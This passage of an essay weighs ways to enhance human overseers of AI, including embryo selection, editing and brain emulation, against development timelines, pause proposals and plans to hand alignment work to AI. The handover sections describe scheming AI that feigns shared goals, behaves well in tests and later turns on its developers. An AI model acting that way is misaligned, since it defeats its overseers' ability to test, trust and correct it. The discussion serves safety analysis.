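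Privacy would limit what overseers agreed to share. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes an experimental decoder that used noninvasive brain scans. It needed long training on each person, and people could defeat it by thinking about something else. An implant that decodes silent speech starts only when its user thinks of a passphrase. Overseers would probably insist on a similar switch, so developers would get only the reactions that overseers chose to reveal.

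Developers could also get richer feedback more cheaply by recording the programmer's pupil size, heart rate or facial expression, or by asking her to rate code on several scales and say how sure she is. Until they have tried these methods and found them inadequate, richer feedback is a weak reason to operate on an overseer's brain.

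## Genetically enhanced overseers and brain emulations

Genetic enhancement would change how the brain develops, whereas an implant has to improve a brain that has already finished developing. A genetically enhanced overseer would need no device and could use her extra ability with every AI system switched off. Brain emulation would run a human mind on a computer. Companies already sell a weak form of genetic enhancement to couples having in vitro fertilisation (IVF), but nobody has come close to emulating a person.

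### Ranking embryos by predicted IQ

Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants. Nearly all of them change IQ by less than half a point each, as TsviBT explains in *Methods for strong human germline engineering*. A *polygenic score* adds up the estimated effects of the variants a person carries. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people.

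To select an embryo, a clinic fertilises several eggs and takes a few cells from each embryo. A laboratory reads the DNA, a company calculates the scores, and the parents choose which embryo to transfer. Nobody alters any DNA. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is:

gain = i(n) × r × √½ × σ

- i(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a normal distribution lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.
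- r is the correlation between the score and the trait. Its square is the share of the trait's variance that the score explains.
- √½, or about 0.71, reflects the similarity of siblings. Embryos from one couple have about half the genetic variance of the whole population.
- σ is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ.

*Illustration 13: the best of ten embryos.* A couple has ten embryos and a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, so r is about 0.35. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo gives an expected gain of 1.54 × 0.35 × 0.71 × 15, or about 6 IQ points.

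Published estimates of the gain from selecting among ten embryos range from about 7 to 11.5 IQ points. Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) calculated a maximum of 11.5 points by assuming that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5, which is equivalent to a score that explains half of the variance. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the upper limit at 9 points, because common variants explain about a third of the variance. The newest figure comes from the American start-up Nucleus Genomics, whose model explains about 19 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability within families, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*.

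| Source of the estimate | Variance the score explains | Published gain | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration 13 | 12% | – | 5.7 |
| Nucleus, from Radar Digital | 19% | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 33% | 9 | 9.4 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 11.5 | 11.5 |

The estimates differ almost entirely because of r. They match the formula closely, which shows that they all used much the same arithmetic. None of them comes from measuring the IQs of children selected as embryos.

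### Losses the formula leaves out

A genetic score can predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies picked up variants that were merely common in well-off families. Such variants help predict which of two strangers did better at school, but not which of two embryos would, because both would grow up in the same home. Companies therefore have to test their scores on siblings, as Nucleus did with about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

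Those siblings were all of European ancestry, like most people in the studies behind such scores. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, warns that predictions are noisier for people of other ancestries. Accuracy can also decline over time within one population. In his extreme example, estimates of how variants affected education in sixteenth-century women would predict nothing about education today. Parents who select an embryo now rely on estimates from people born generations earlier.

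The number n should count only embryos that would lead to a birth. If five of the ten embryos in Illustration 13 would fail to implant or miscarry, the expected gain falls to about 4 points. A typical IVF cycle produces only about five embryos to begin with, according to *Superbabies putting the pieces together*. Parents may also care about more than IQ. If they give equal weight to IQ and three unrelated health traits, the expected gain on each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone.

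### What companies sell

Porneso names four American start-ups that score embryos for complex traits: Genomic Prediction, Nucleus, Herasight and Orchid. In June 2025, Nucleus launched a $5,999 service that covered intelligence, baldness and left-handedness, as Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* reports. That August, The Wall Street Journal found parents paying up to $50,000 for services that promised to screen for IQ, according to a UC Davis magazine.

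Nucleus's latest model gives a headline figure of 14.3 IQ points for ten embryos. This is the expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos, twice the gain over an average one. Without the scores, most couples would make a choice closer to a random embryo than to the worst, so the relevant gain is 7.2 points.

In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It concluded that the company had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) indicates that the company was still offering predictions of intelligence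 in December.

The watchdog's conclusion is compatible with the company's own statistics. If the model explains 19 per cent of the differences between siblings, the top-scoring embryo of ten would have the highest adult IQ only about one time in four, compared with one time in ten for a random pick.

Professional bodies are more sceptical. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that the evidence did not support offering polygenic screening to patients, and that selecting for intelligence was outside the scope of its field. In *Want a tall, smart child?*, University of Melbourne researchers called the predictions extremely uncertain and put the likely benefit at perhaps a few IQ points. A Live Science article (2026) reports that scientists have not agreed how accurate a score must be before it is used on embryos, and that companies have little obligation to reveal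 which studies they rely on. But Porneso writes that the field split when it emerged that respected geneticists were behind some of the companies.

### Stronger forms of selection

Choosing among more embryos has quickly diminishing returns. TsviBT calculates that, with a score that correlates with IQ at 0.4, increasing the number of embryos from one to 100 adds about 10 IQ points, and increasing it from 100 to a million adds only another 10. He therefore looks at methods that select eggs, sperm or single chromosomes, or that select repeatedly. The table gives his estimates using the same score.

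| Method | What the laboratory would do | Estimated gain in IQ | Main unsolved step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg and sperm selection | Combine the best of 1,000 eggs with the best of 10,000 sperm | 21 points | Growing eggs from stem cells, and reading a sperm's DNA without destroying it |
| Chromosome selection | Collect the best chromosomes from two parents' eggs and sperm in one cell | About 40 points | Moving chromosomes between cells intact |
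| Iterated selection | Breed cells in a dish for several generations, keeping the best each time | More than 60 points | Triggering the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, then restoring the cell's epigenetic state |

Iterated selection can go furthest because every generation reshuffles the DNA, producing new combinations to choose from. A gain of 60 points is four standard deviations. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* includes a guess that it might cost a few hundred thousand dollars per child at first.

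These figures come from simulations of a simplified genome. TsviBT says that he is not a biologist and that the link between his mathematics and real cells is shakier than the mathematics. All the gains are proportional to r, so if only half of the score's correlation with IQ comes from the variants' own effects, the 60-point gain falls to 30.

### The cell's epigenetic state

TsviBT thinks the main bottleneck in strong genetic enhancement is the cell's *epigenetic state*, the chemical marks on and around DNA that help control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry different patterns of these marks, and a fetus needs both to grow normally. He thinks polygenic scores are already good enough for strong enhancement, and that producing a cell with the desired DNA is not the hardest part.

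Cloning shows what can go wrong without the correct epigenetic marks. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep transferred DNA from 277 cells of an adult sheep's udder. This produced 29 implantable embryos, and only one lamb was born. An embryo with nearly correct marks may be more worrying than one that fails at once, because it could grow into a sick child.

Nobody knows exactly which marks a human embryo needs or how to put them on a cell that lacks them. Growing the cell in an adult's ovary probably wouldn't help, because eggs seem to acquire their marks slowly, before puberty. Iterated selection makes the problem unavoidable because each round joins maternal and paternal DNA in a single chromosome, which ends up with a mixture of maternal and paternal marks.

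Chromosome selection might avoid the problem, because chromosomes from eggs, sperm or early embryos already have the right marks and might keep them if technicians could move the chromosomes quickly. But chromosomes are tiny and break easily, and nobody has yet assembled a human embryo this way.

### Editing embryos and adults

Editing changes the DNA itself, usually with a tool such as CRISPR that acts at a chosen place in the genome. If each variant adds less than half a point, a gain of 45 points requires at least 90 edits and probably several hundred. In TsviBT's example, a laboratory makes 20 edits per round, and each round takes about two weeks of growth. At that rate, 300 edits would take about 30 weeks, during which the cells would lose epigenetic marks and pick up mutations, some of which can cause cancer.

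Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. A score may show that a stretch of DNA is associated with higher IQ without showing which of several neighbouring variants is responsible. Selection keeps the whole stretch, including the right variant, but an editor has to pick one and may change the wrong letter. The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) called for more basic research on controlling edits in human embryos and detecting unintended ones. *How to Make Superbabies*, by a writer who was researching large-scale editing with a co-founder, lays out a plan for overcoming such barriers. A Herasight representative was more cautious, saying in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that making many edits at once may be "quite a few years away". He gave priority to growing eggs in the laboratory, which would give parents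 more embryos to choose from.

Editing an adult's brain would avoid the wait for a child to grow up and would not require a cell that can develop into a baby. Each edit would probably achieve less, because the editing molecules have to reach a large share of the brain's neurons and current methods reach few of them. Some variants also affect the brain only while it is developing, so changing them in an adult would have no effect.

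*Illustration 14: the same edits in an embryo and an adult.* A set of edits would add 30 IQ points if doctors made them in an embryo. In an adult, the edits reach 40 per cent of neurons, and half of their effect comes from variants that matter only during development. If the benefit is proportional to the share of neurons edited, the adult gains 30 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6 points.

### What a higher IQ would buy in oversight

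An employer would want an enhanced programmer to find more bugs, and IQ is only a proxy for that skill. If IQ correlates at k with skill at finding errors, a gain of x standard deviations in IQ raises that skill by k × x standard deviations. Even this assumes that raising someone's IQ improves her reviewing as much as the correlation suggests.

*Illustration 15: selecting embryos or selecting applicants.* Suppose k is 0.5. A 6-point gain from embryo selection is 0.4 standard deviations of IQ, which raises reviewing skill by 0.2 standard deviations and moves an average reviewer from the 50th percentile to the 58th. A company could instead give ten ordinary applicants a bug-finding test that also has a correlation of 0.5 with reviewing skill, and hire the top scorer. The same formula, without the factor for siblings, gives an expected gain of 1.54 × 0.5, or 0.77 standard deviations, which corresponds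 to the 78th percentile.

Hiring is almost four times as effective in this example, and the company can do it this week. Stronger enhancement would be more effective than hiring, but by less than you would expect from the IQ gain. A gain of 60 points would give an average person an IQ that about one person in 30,000 has, but with k at 0.5, her reviewing skill would rise by two standard deviations, to a level that about one person in 44 reaches. Enhancement is essential only if an oversight task needs more ability than any existing person has.

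Small gains could still increase the supply of exceptional people. If a whole generation's average IQ rose by 6 points, the share above 145 would rise from about one in 740 to one in 215. That would require nearly everyone to use IVF, and even then nobody could choose which children went into AI oversight. D'Agostino (2026) points out in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are now buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't buy. If that advantage proved real, the first enhanced overseers would come from those families.

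Enhancing an overseer has one advantage over giving her an AI assistant, because the improvement in her judgment is her own and not borrowed from the system she is checking. Her accuracy on items the AI gets wrong, h₀, could therefore rise without her mistakes becoming more like the AI's. However, enhanced overseers might make mistakes similar to one another's. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* notes that strong selection makes siblings more alike than usual, and that giving many children the same edits might affect their thinking in the same way. A majority vote among such people would correct fewer errors than a vote among people who think less alike.

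Predictions also become unreliable for genomes far outside the range researchers have studied. Polygenic scores assume that the effects of variants add up, which works reasonably well for ordinary combinations. The genome behind the 60-point gain would score ten standard deviations above average, which would happen by chance in about one in 10²³ people. Although some living people have an IQ of 160, none has a genome with a score near the one predicted to produce it. TsviBT expects that pushing IQ too high would cause severe physical problems, though nobody knows at what IQ they would begin.

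Oversight also depends on traits other than intelligence. The programmer needs the patience to check the hundredth change as carefully as the first, and the willingness to reject work that everyone else likes. TsviBT says that geneticists need much more data on personality, and he warns against extremes in it too. Conscientiousness might make a person careful at somewhat high levels but obsessive at very high ones. Overseers also need wisdom, because a brilliant reviewer could check every line of a plan correctly and still fail to ask whether anyone should carry it out. Wisdom is harder still to score, because researchers would first need a good test of it.

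### A human mind on a computer

Brain emulation is the limiting case of human enhancement, because it would give a human mind some of the advantages of software. It would need three steps:

1. A scanner records a brain's neurons and connections in enough detail to capture how that particular person thinks.
2. Software turns the scan into a model of how each neuron responds to the others.
3. A computer runs the model, with simulated senses or a robot body so that the person can see, read and communicate.

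Researchers are uncertain how much detail the scan must capture. A wiring diagram may not be enough if memory and personality also depend on the chemistry of each connection. Scale is another difficulty. Researchers have mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has about 86 billion.

A biological brain has to fit inside a skull and run on the energy a body can supply. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that genetic engineering could produce larger brains in larger skulls, but those would eventually reach limits too. An emulation doesn't have to fit inside a skull, and its operators could copy it, run it faster on better chips or add neurons to it.

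Brain emulation would undermine the fixed-human assumption more thoroughly than any genetic method, because an emulated overseer would get faster or cheaper to run whenever computers improved, whereas genetic enhancement gives a one-off gain. Better hardware would raise both a(t) and h. AI might still pull ahead through better software, since developers can redesign an AI more easily than a brain that nobody fully understands.

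*Illustration 16: an emulated programmer.* When the amount of code tripled in Illustration 11, the programmer could read only a third of the changes and caught 20 per cent of the bugs. Enough copies of her emulation could read every change between them. If each copy started from a recording of her when she was rested and stopped before it got tired, the copies might also examine every change closely. They would then catch 75 per cent of the bugs, the share she recognises when she looks closely.

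A million more copies would not catch the remaining 25 per cent if they all lacked the same knowledge. But the copies could learn, and at 100 times normal speed, one could spend what felt like a year studying an unfamiliar technique in less than four days. Emulation would also let developers build something close to HCH, the idealised tree of a person consulting copies of herself, without first training a model to imitate her.

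Speeding up a human emulation closes only the gap in speed. Like the sped-up dog in Vinge's example, the emulation might never reach the insights of a superintelligence, however fast it ran. Adding neurons might help, but nobody knows how to add them usefully, and the changes might alter what the person cared about.

### When emulation only partly succeeds

A project that failed to copy a person could still produce a powerful AI. To turn a scan into a working mind, researchers would have to learn a great deal about how brains learn and plan. Long before they could reproduce any individual accurately, they might be able to use that knowledge to build *neuromorphic AI*, which imitates the brain's general design without copying a particular person.

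*Biological superintelligence* treats both emulations and coarse simulations of the brain as human enough that they would not need to be aligned. This is plausible for an accurate copy of someone trustworthy, because people who knew her would have good reasons to expect the copy to behave as she did. A coarse simulation offers no such evidence, since it might capture the brain's ability to learn and plan but omit the instincts and the childhood that lead most people to care about others. One commenter on the post, who works on alignment, regards brain-like AI as another kind of AI that needs aligning.

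A coarse simulation would also be as easy to copy and speed up as an emulation, and probably easier to build, so a programme meant to raise h could raise a(t) first. Developers might reduce this danger by perfecting scanners before trying to work out how brains compute, since a detailed scan is most useful for copying a particular person. But once a detailed scan existed, other researchers could study it to learn how to build a mind that isn't a copy of anyone.

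## Whether enhanced overseers could arrive in time

Every way of improving an overseer takes time, during which AI keeps advancing. AI assistance is much quicker than the other routes, because a company can give its reviewers a new model within months of training it.

### How long each route takes

Implants that improve thinking are years away at best, since nobody yet knows how to build one. Editing adults' genes looks no quicker. A writer who once proposed doing so calls his proposal "very overly optimistic" in the comments on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, and says it needs major breakthroughs. He thinks genetic engineering of embryos is quite likely to work within a couple of decades.

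An enhanced child would also need perhaps 15 to 25 years to grow up and become a researcher. A child conceived now using embryo selection could start work between about 2042 and 2052, with an advantage of a few IQ points. A supporter commenting on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA is human intelligence amplification) guesses that stronger methods might take 5 to 10 years to develop with $200 million to $1 billion in funding. The first strongly enhanced researchers would then arrive in 20 to 35 years, between about 2046 and 2061. Another commenter guesses 50 years, because he expects one lightly modified generation to reach adulthood before anyone attempts larger changes.

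### How far the AI trend can be extended

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues for METR, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year and roughly a hundredfold increase in two. The best public models have reached a time horizon of 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

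At this pace, the time horizon would reach 80,000 hours, about a working career, in mid-2030. After 20 years it would be about 26 million times the age of the universe. No person could do a task of that length, so the measure would become meaningless long before an enhanced child grew up.

The trend might also slow sooner. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expect growth in training compute and human research labour to slow, though AI that automates research could make up for it.

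Doublings of the time horizon also do not all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Difficulty may also rise unevenly among longer tasks.

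Errors in the time horizons themselves matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

The gap between benchmark results and real work is a bigger difficulty. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own. If AI performance improved as fast on real work as on the benchmark, it would lag by about a year and a half, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

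AI is also weaker at judgment, which oversight depends on. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Unaided people may therefore remain useful overseers for longer than the trend on software tasks suggests.

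But the case against waiting for enhanced overseers doesn't depend on the trend continuing. If progress slowed to a tenth of its current pace, time horizons would still grow about a hundredfold in 20 years and more than 3,000-fold in 35.

### The chance of arriving first

Forecasts for advanced AI range from next year to many decades from now. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. A company would rather have such AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

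*HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes a substantial chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within ten years and a substantial chance that it takes many decades. The prospects for enhancement are very different in these two cases.

*Illustration 17: arriving before superintelligence.* Suppose that superintelligence has the same chance of arriving in every year until it does. If it has an even chance of arriving within m years, an enhancement that takes T years arrives first with probability:

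P = 0.5^(T/m)

The table uses 10 years for an implant, which is only a placeholder, and 25 years for a genetically enhanced researcher.

| Even chance of superintelligence within | AI assistance (6 months) | Implant (10 years) | Genetic enhancement (25 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 89% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10 years | 97% | 50% | 18% |
| 30 years | 99% | 79% | 56% |

Speeding up the research can be worthwhile even if it will probably still finish too late. In the middle row, cutting the genetic route from 35 years to 25 doubles its chance of arriving first, from 9 to 18 per cent. In the top row, the same cut makes almost no difference.

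These figures favor enhancement because they count an overseer who arrives the day before superintelligence as a success, even though she would need time to do something useful.

### Stopping AI first

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhanced people to win a race against AI. Their plan begins by ending the race:

1. Governments shut down frontier AI development.
2. Scientists enhance a large number of researchers to one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann.
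3. Those researchers spend years or decades working out how to build a superintelligence that shares human goals.

*Why would making humans smarter help?* says that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". It argues that even if early AI helped to produce people well past Einstein's level, they probably couldn't solve alignment quickly enough in an arms race. The plan therefore depends on halting AI development, so that AI capability, a(t), stays still while human ability, h, rises. A one-off gain in human ability would then narrow the gap for as long as the shutdown lasted, whereas in a race AI progress would eventually cancel it out.

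They want more capable researchers because they think people today can't tell a real solution to alignment from one that merely looks good. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who were sure they understood how to make gold. In most sciences, researchers can recover from such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might kill everyone. They cite Einstein as someone who reached the right theory from very little evidence. They hope that people slightly more capable than him would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't.

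The hope is that enhanced people would judge their own ideas better, but raising IQ might not achieve this. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that millions of people have an IQ above 145, but almost none of them work on AI risk. He concludes that intelligence does little for strategic judgment. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they recommend investing in other options too.

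The shutdown would also have to last 30 to 45 years if enhanced researchers took 20 to 35 years to arrive and then needed ten years for the work. The main plan in *AI 2040* would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, when a child conceived now would be about 12.

*AI 2040* also outlines a longer pause, Plan S, but without enhancement. A co-author explained in the comments that better public debate or reliable lie detectors might also prepare the world, and that enhanced children might simply build superintelligence faster. He thought raising the whole population's IQ by three standard deviations would take at least about 40 years. An advocate of enhancement replied that this is exactly what people should do with the extra time. Another commenter suggested dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, so that companies would need 10 to 20 years to catch up if the agreement collapsed.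 If governments agreed to that, a pause long enough for enhancement could become more realistic.

### Whether enhancement lowers the risk

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT, makes a case for enhancement that doesn't rely only on a few exceptional researchers solving alignment. He begins with the *reversal test*. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would lower the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the current level were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. He acknowledges that this isn't a proof.

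He then gives some reasons:

- Good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. It is easier to make nuclear material melt down than to build a working reactor, and easier to build a destructive AI than a beneficial one.
- People would have less reason to gamble on AI if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing.
- Smarter leaders of AI companies might recognise the danger and stop.
- AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were obviously more capable than they were.

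In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he lists ways enhancement could backfire. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some give him pause.

Enhanced people might go into AI research, as many clever people do now, because it pays well and suits people who like technical puzzles. They might speed up theoretical work the most, since it depends on difficult ideas. Theoretical work is also the hardest kind to regulate, because researchers can do it on ordinary computers, whereas large training runs need data centres that governments can find.

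Regulation might not speed up as much as research. Explaining the danger to politicians and negotiating between governments would take time even if people had plenty of ideas. Most people now alive would get little or no enhancement, so enhanced researchers could outpace the officials meant to restrain them. Companies or governments might also hurry to build AI before an enhanced generation could overtake or stop them.

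Alignment research may also benefit less from extra talent than AI development does. AI developers can try many ideas at once and see which ones work, while alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments to run and have to understand many known obstacles before making progress.

*Illustration 18.* Suppose alignment needs 40 more years of research at the current pace, and dangerous AI needs 20. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, alignment takes 20 years and dangerous AI takes 10, so alignment still comes too late. For alignment to come first, its speedup factor would have to be more than twice that of AI development.

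TsviBT replies that if society reliably directs its most capable people towards dangerous work, fixing that is another difficult problem that more intelligence would help solve. But the people who could fix it might arrive after the damage is done. The reversal test has a similar weakness, because it compares two levels of intelligence and ignores the disruption of moving between them. TsviBT's own list includes the possibility that a rapid change would weaken institutions adapted to people as they are.

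A shutdown that covered theoretical research would remove much of the danger, because it would stop enhanced people from speeding up AI development. It would have to be strict, since theoretical research would be the hardest kind for governments to detect.

### Handing the work to AI

*Handover* means leaving safety research and strategic decisions almost entirely to AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt describes how to make it safer in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by an AI safety research group. He would hand over to AI only slightly above the minimum ability needed for the work, roughly that of the best human experts:

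1. Developers first rule out *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share their goals, and anything else that would make tests of its behaviour misleading.
2. They test whether the AI has good judgment and tries to do good work, even on open-ended tasks that people can't easily check.
3. They improve it until it does well, while taking care not to train it merely to pass the tests.
4. They hand over the work, and the AI makes its successors safer and wiser before trusting them with more.

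Greenblatt doesn't want to wait for a more capable AI because it would probably be harder to align and more likely to scheme. A more capable AI would also save little time, because AI at the level of top experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people. At that speed, each copy could do 25 years of thinking in ten months. The slow part is the human work needed beforehand to make the handover safe, which takes months.

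He hopes the first AI doesn't have to be perfect. If it is good enough to improve its successors' alignment and judgment, each generation could make the next handover safer. He tentatively gives an AI with a good start more than a 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, even with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month, over other dangers. That estimate leaves out much of the problem, because he mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming.

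Greenblatt focuses on developers who are in a rush. He says that a rushed handover to AIs carries huge risks, and he would much rather have more time. But he expects a pause of several decades, or reliance on emulated minds, to be harder to achieve.

### Whether the two plans are the same

The plan to enhance people and the plan to use AI both assume that people today probably can't solve alignment in time, so both look for someone or something that can. Yudkowsky and Soares describe enhancement as a more realistic way of "passing the whole problem off to some smarter entity". They object to using AI for this because people couldn't check whether its proposal was safe. But unenhanced people might not be able to check an enhanced researcher's proposal either, in which case they would have to trust the researcher, just as they would have to trust the AI.

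Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people come "pre-aligned", because an enhanced researcher would have essentially the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and even the most intelligent people share most people's basic concern for others. An AI that sounds friendly might have very different motives. Enhancement therefore tries to add ability to people whose motives others have reason to trust, while handover involves trying to establish that an already capable AI has good motives. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would keep their values if the enhancements were modest, but they accept that a group of enhanced people might try to seize power.

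Defenders of handover can answer that AI is much easier to test than an enhanced person. Developers can put the same AI through thousands of situations, change one detail at a time and retrain it if it fails. Once they trust a version, they can copy it. Nobody could do this with a person, and a mistake in enhancing children might not show until they were adults.

This advantage depends on the AI behaving honestly in tests. A scheming AI can behave well until it has power, and all its copies may then turn on their developers together. People can deceive too, but a group of enhanced researchers wouldn't all have exactly the same motives, so some might expose the others.

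The two plans also take different risks with ability. Greenblatt's first AI would be about as capable as the best human experts, though much faster, and people know roughly what work of that quality looks like. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers more capable than anyone who has ever lived, which is a larger jump in ability, although handover involves a larger jump in motives. The plans have the same form, but evidence that one would work does little to show whether the other would.

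### Choosing between them

The choice depends partly on how likely a pause is to last.

*Illustration 19: when to try for a long pause.* Let d be the chance that handover succeeds without a pause, and v the chance that enhanced researchers succeed if a pause lasts long enough. If the pause collapses, developers attempt a handover anyway, with a chance of success e. Trying for a pause is better if its chance of lasting, s, satisfies:

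s > (d − e) / (v − e)

This assumes that v is greater than both d and e. The two rows use invented numbers.

| How hard alignment is | Handover now (d) | Enhanced researchers (v) | Handover after a failed pause (e) | Pause must last with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach of today's experts | 60% | 80% | 50% | More than 33% |
| Beyond today's experts | 10% | 50% | 5% | More than 11% |

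Someone who thinks alignment is very hard should therefore be willing to try for a pause even if it will probably fail. If people used the time well, a handover after a failed pause might even go better than one now. Trying would then be worthwhile however unlikely the pause was to last.

If advanced AI is a few years away and nobody stops it, genetic enhancement can't contribute, and handover is the only one of these plans that developers could carry out in time. Handover is a reasonable choice if AI at the level of today's experts could solve alignment and developers could detect scheming. If AI is decades away, or a pause holds for decades, people could prepare a handover more carefully and also pursue enhancement. Enhancement would matter most if solving alignment takes more ability than anyone has now.

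Neither plan works if AI is close, alignment is beyond today's experts and development continues. The enhanced researchers would arrive too late, and an AI capable enough to solve the problem might already be too dangerous to trust. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the world is in this position, so they put the shutdown first and say people who reject enhancement should still support the shutdown.

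## Whether augmented judgment is still human judgment

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather trust enhanced people than AI because enhanced people would still be human. Alignment needs human judgment for two purposes, and being human is an advantage only if enhanced people's judgment would still serve those purposes. An augmentation can make a person better at one while making her less suitable for the other.

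### Catching errors and settling what people want

One job of human review is to catch errors. Suppose an AI writes a program to pay housing benefit, with a bug that skips every tenth claimant. An AI reviewer misses the bug, but a human programmer finds it. To do so, she must be competent enough to recognise it and independent enough not to miss it for the same reason the AI reviewer did. She doesn't need to be human, because the claimants would be just as well off if something else could find such bugs as reliably and independently.

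The other job is to settle what people want. Somebody has to decide whether the program should stop paying a claimant who missed a deadline because he was in hospital. Nobody can answer that by testing the code, because the question is what the code should do. Whoever decides needs *standing*, meaning that the people affected have a reason to accept her decision as made on their behalf.

A person can have standing to judge for others because she resembles them or because they have authorised her. Someone who answers a survey speaks for others because she is like them. A judge may be unlike the people in her court, but she holds her office under rules that they can change. The standing of people who rate chatbot answers rests mostly on resemblance, since nobody elected them and developers treat their preferences as a sample of users' preferences. Enhancement would make an overseer less like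 the people she decides for, but it need not affect her authorisation.

Enhancement might make the programmer much better at finding the bug, but also so quick with paperwork that she can't imagine how anyone misses a deadline. An AI assistant might have the opposite effect. Its summaries of ten thousand letters from claimants could give her a better idea of what they want, while its code reviews could lead her to miss the same bugs it misses.

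People can also be wrong about what they want. A rater in a hurry may pick the friendlier of two answers and regret it later, and her choice may depend on how the question is worded. Because a person's first answer isn't always a good guide to their values, augmentation could in principle help people work out what they value, too.

### Tools as parts of the mind

An overseer who relies on an AI assistant might insist that its judgments are her own. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known argument for this kind of claim. It begins with Tetris players judging whether a falling shape will fit a slot. They can rotate the shape in their heads in about a second, or on the screen in about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and they often rotate it on the screen just to find out whether it fits. If a brain implant did the same rotation, most people would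 call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers argue that rotating the shape with a button should count as thinking too.

Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to remember in a notebook. Inga, whose memory is normal, hears about an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. They point to four features of the case:

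1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary, but they conclude that Otto himself is best regarded as a combination of organism and notebook. On this view, there is no sharp boundary around an unaided human, and switching off the programmer's assistant to test her would be like removing part of her brain. A company that updated the assistant overnight would also have changed the overseer, so whoever had judged her fit for the job would have to reassess her.

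Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that a close connection to a thinking system doesn't make something part of that system, just as the nerves that make a muscle contract are not part of the muscle. They mock the opposing argument by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. They propose that thinking must involve representations whose meaning, unlike a stop sign's, doesn't come from social convention. Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that these objections fail and that minds like ours can extend into the world without any radically new technology.

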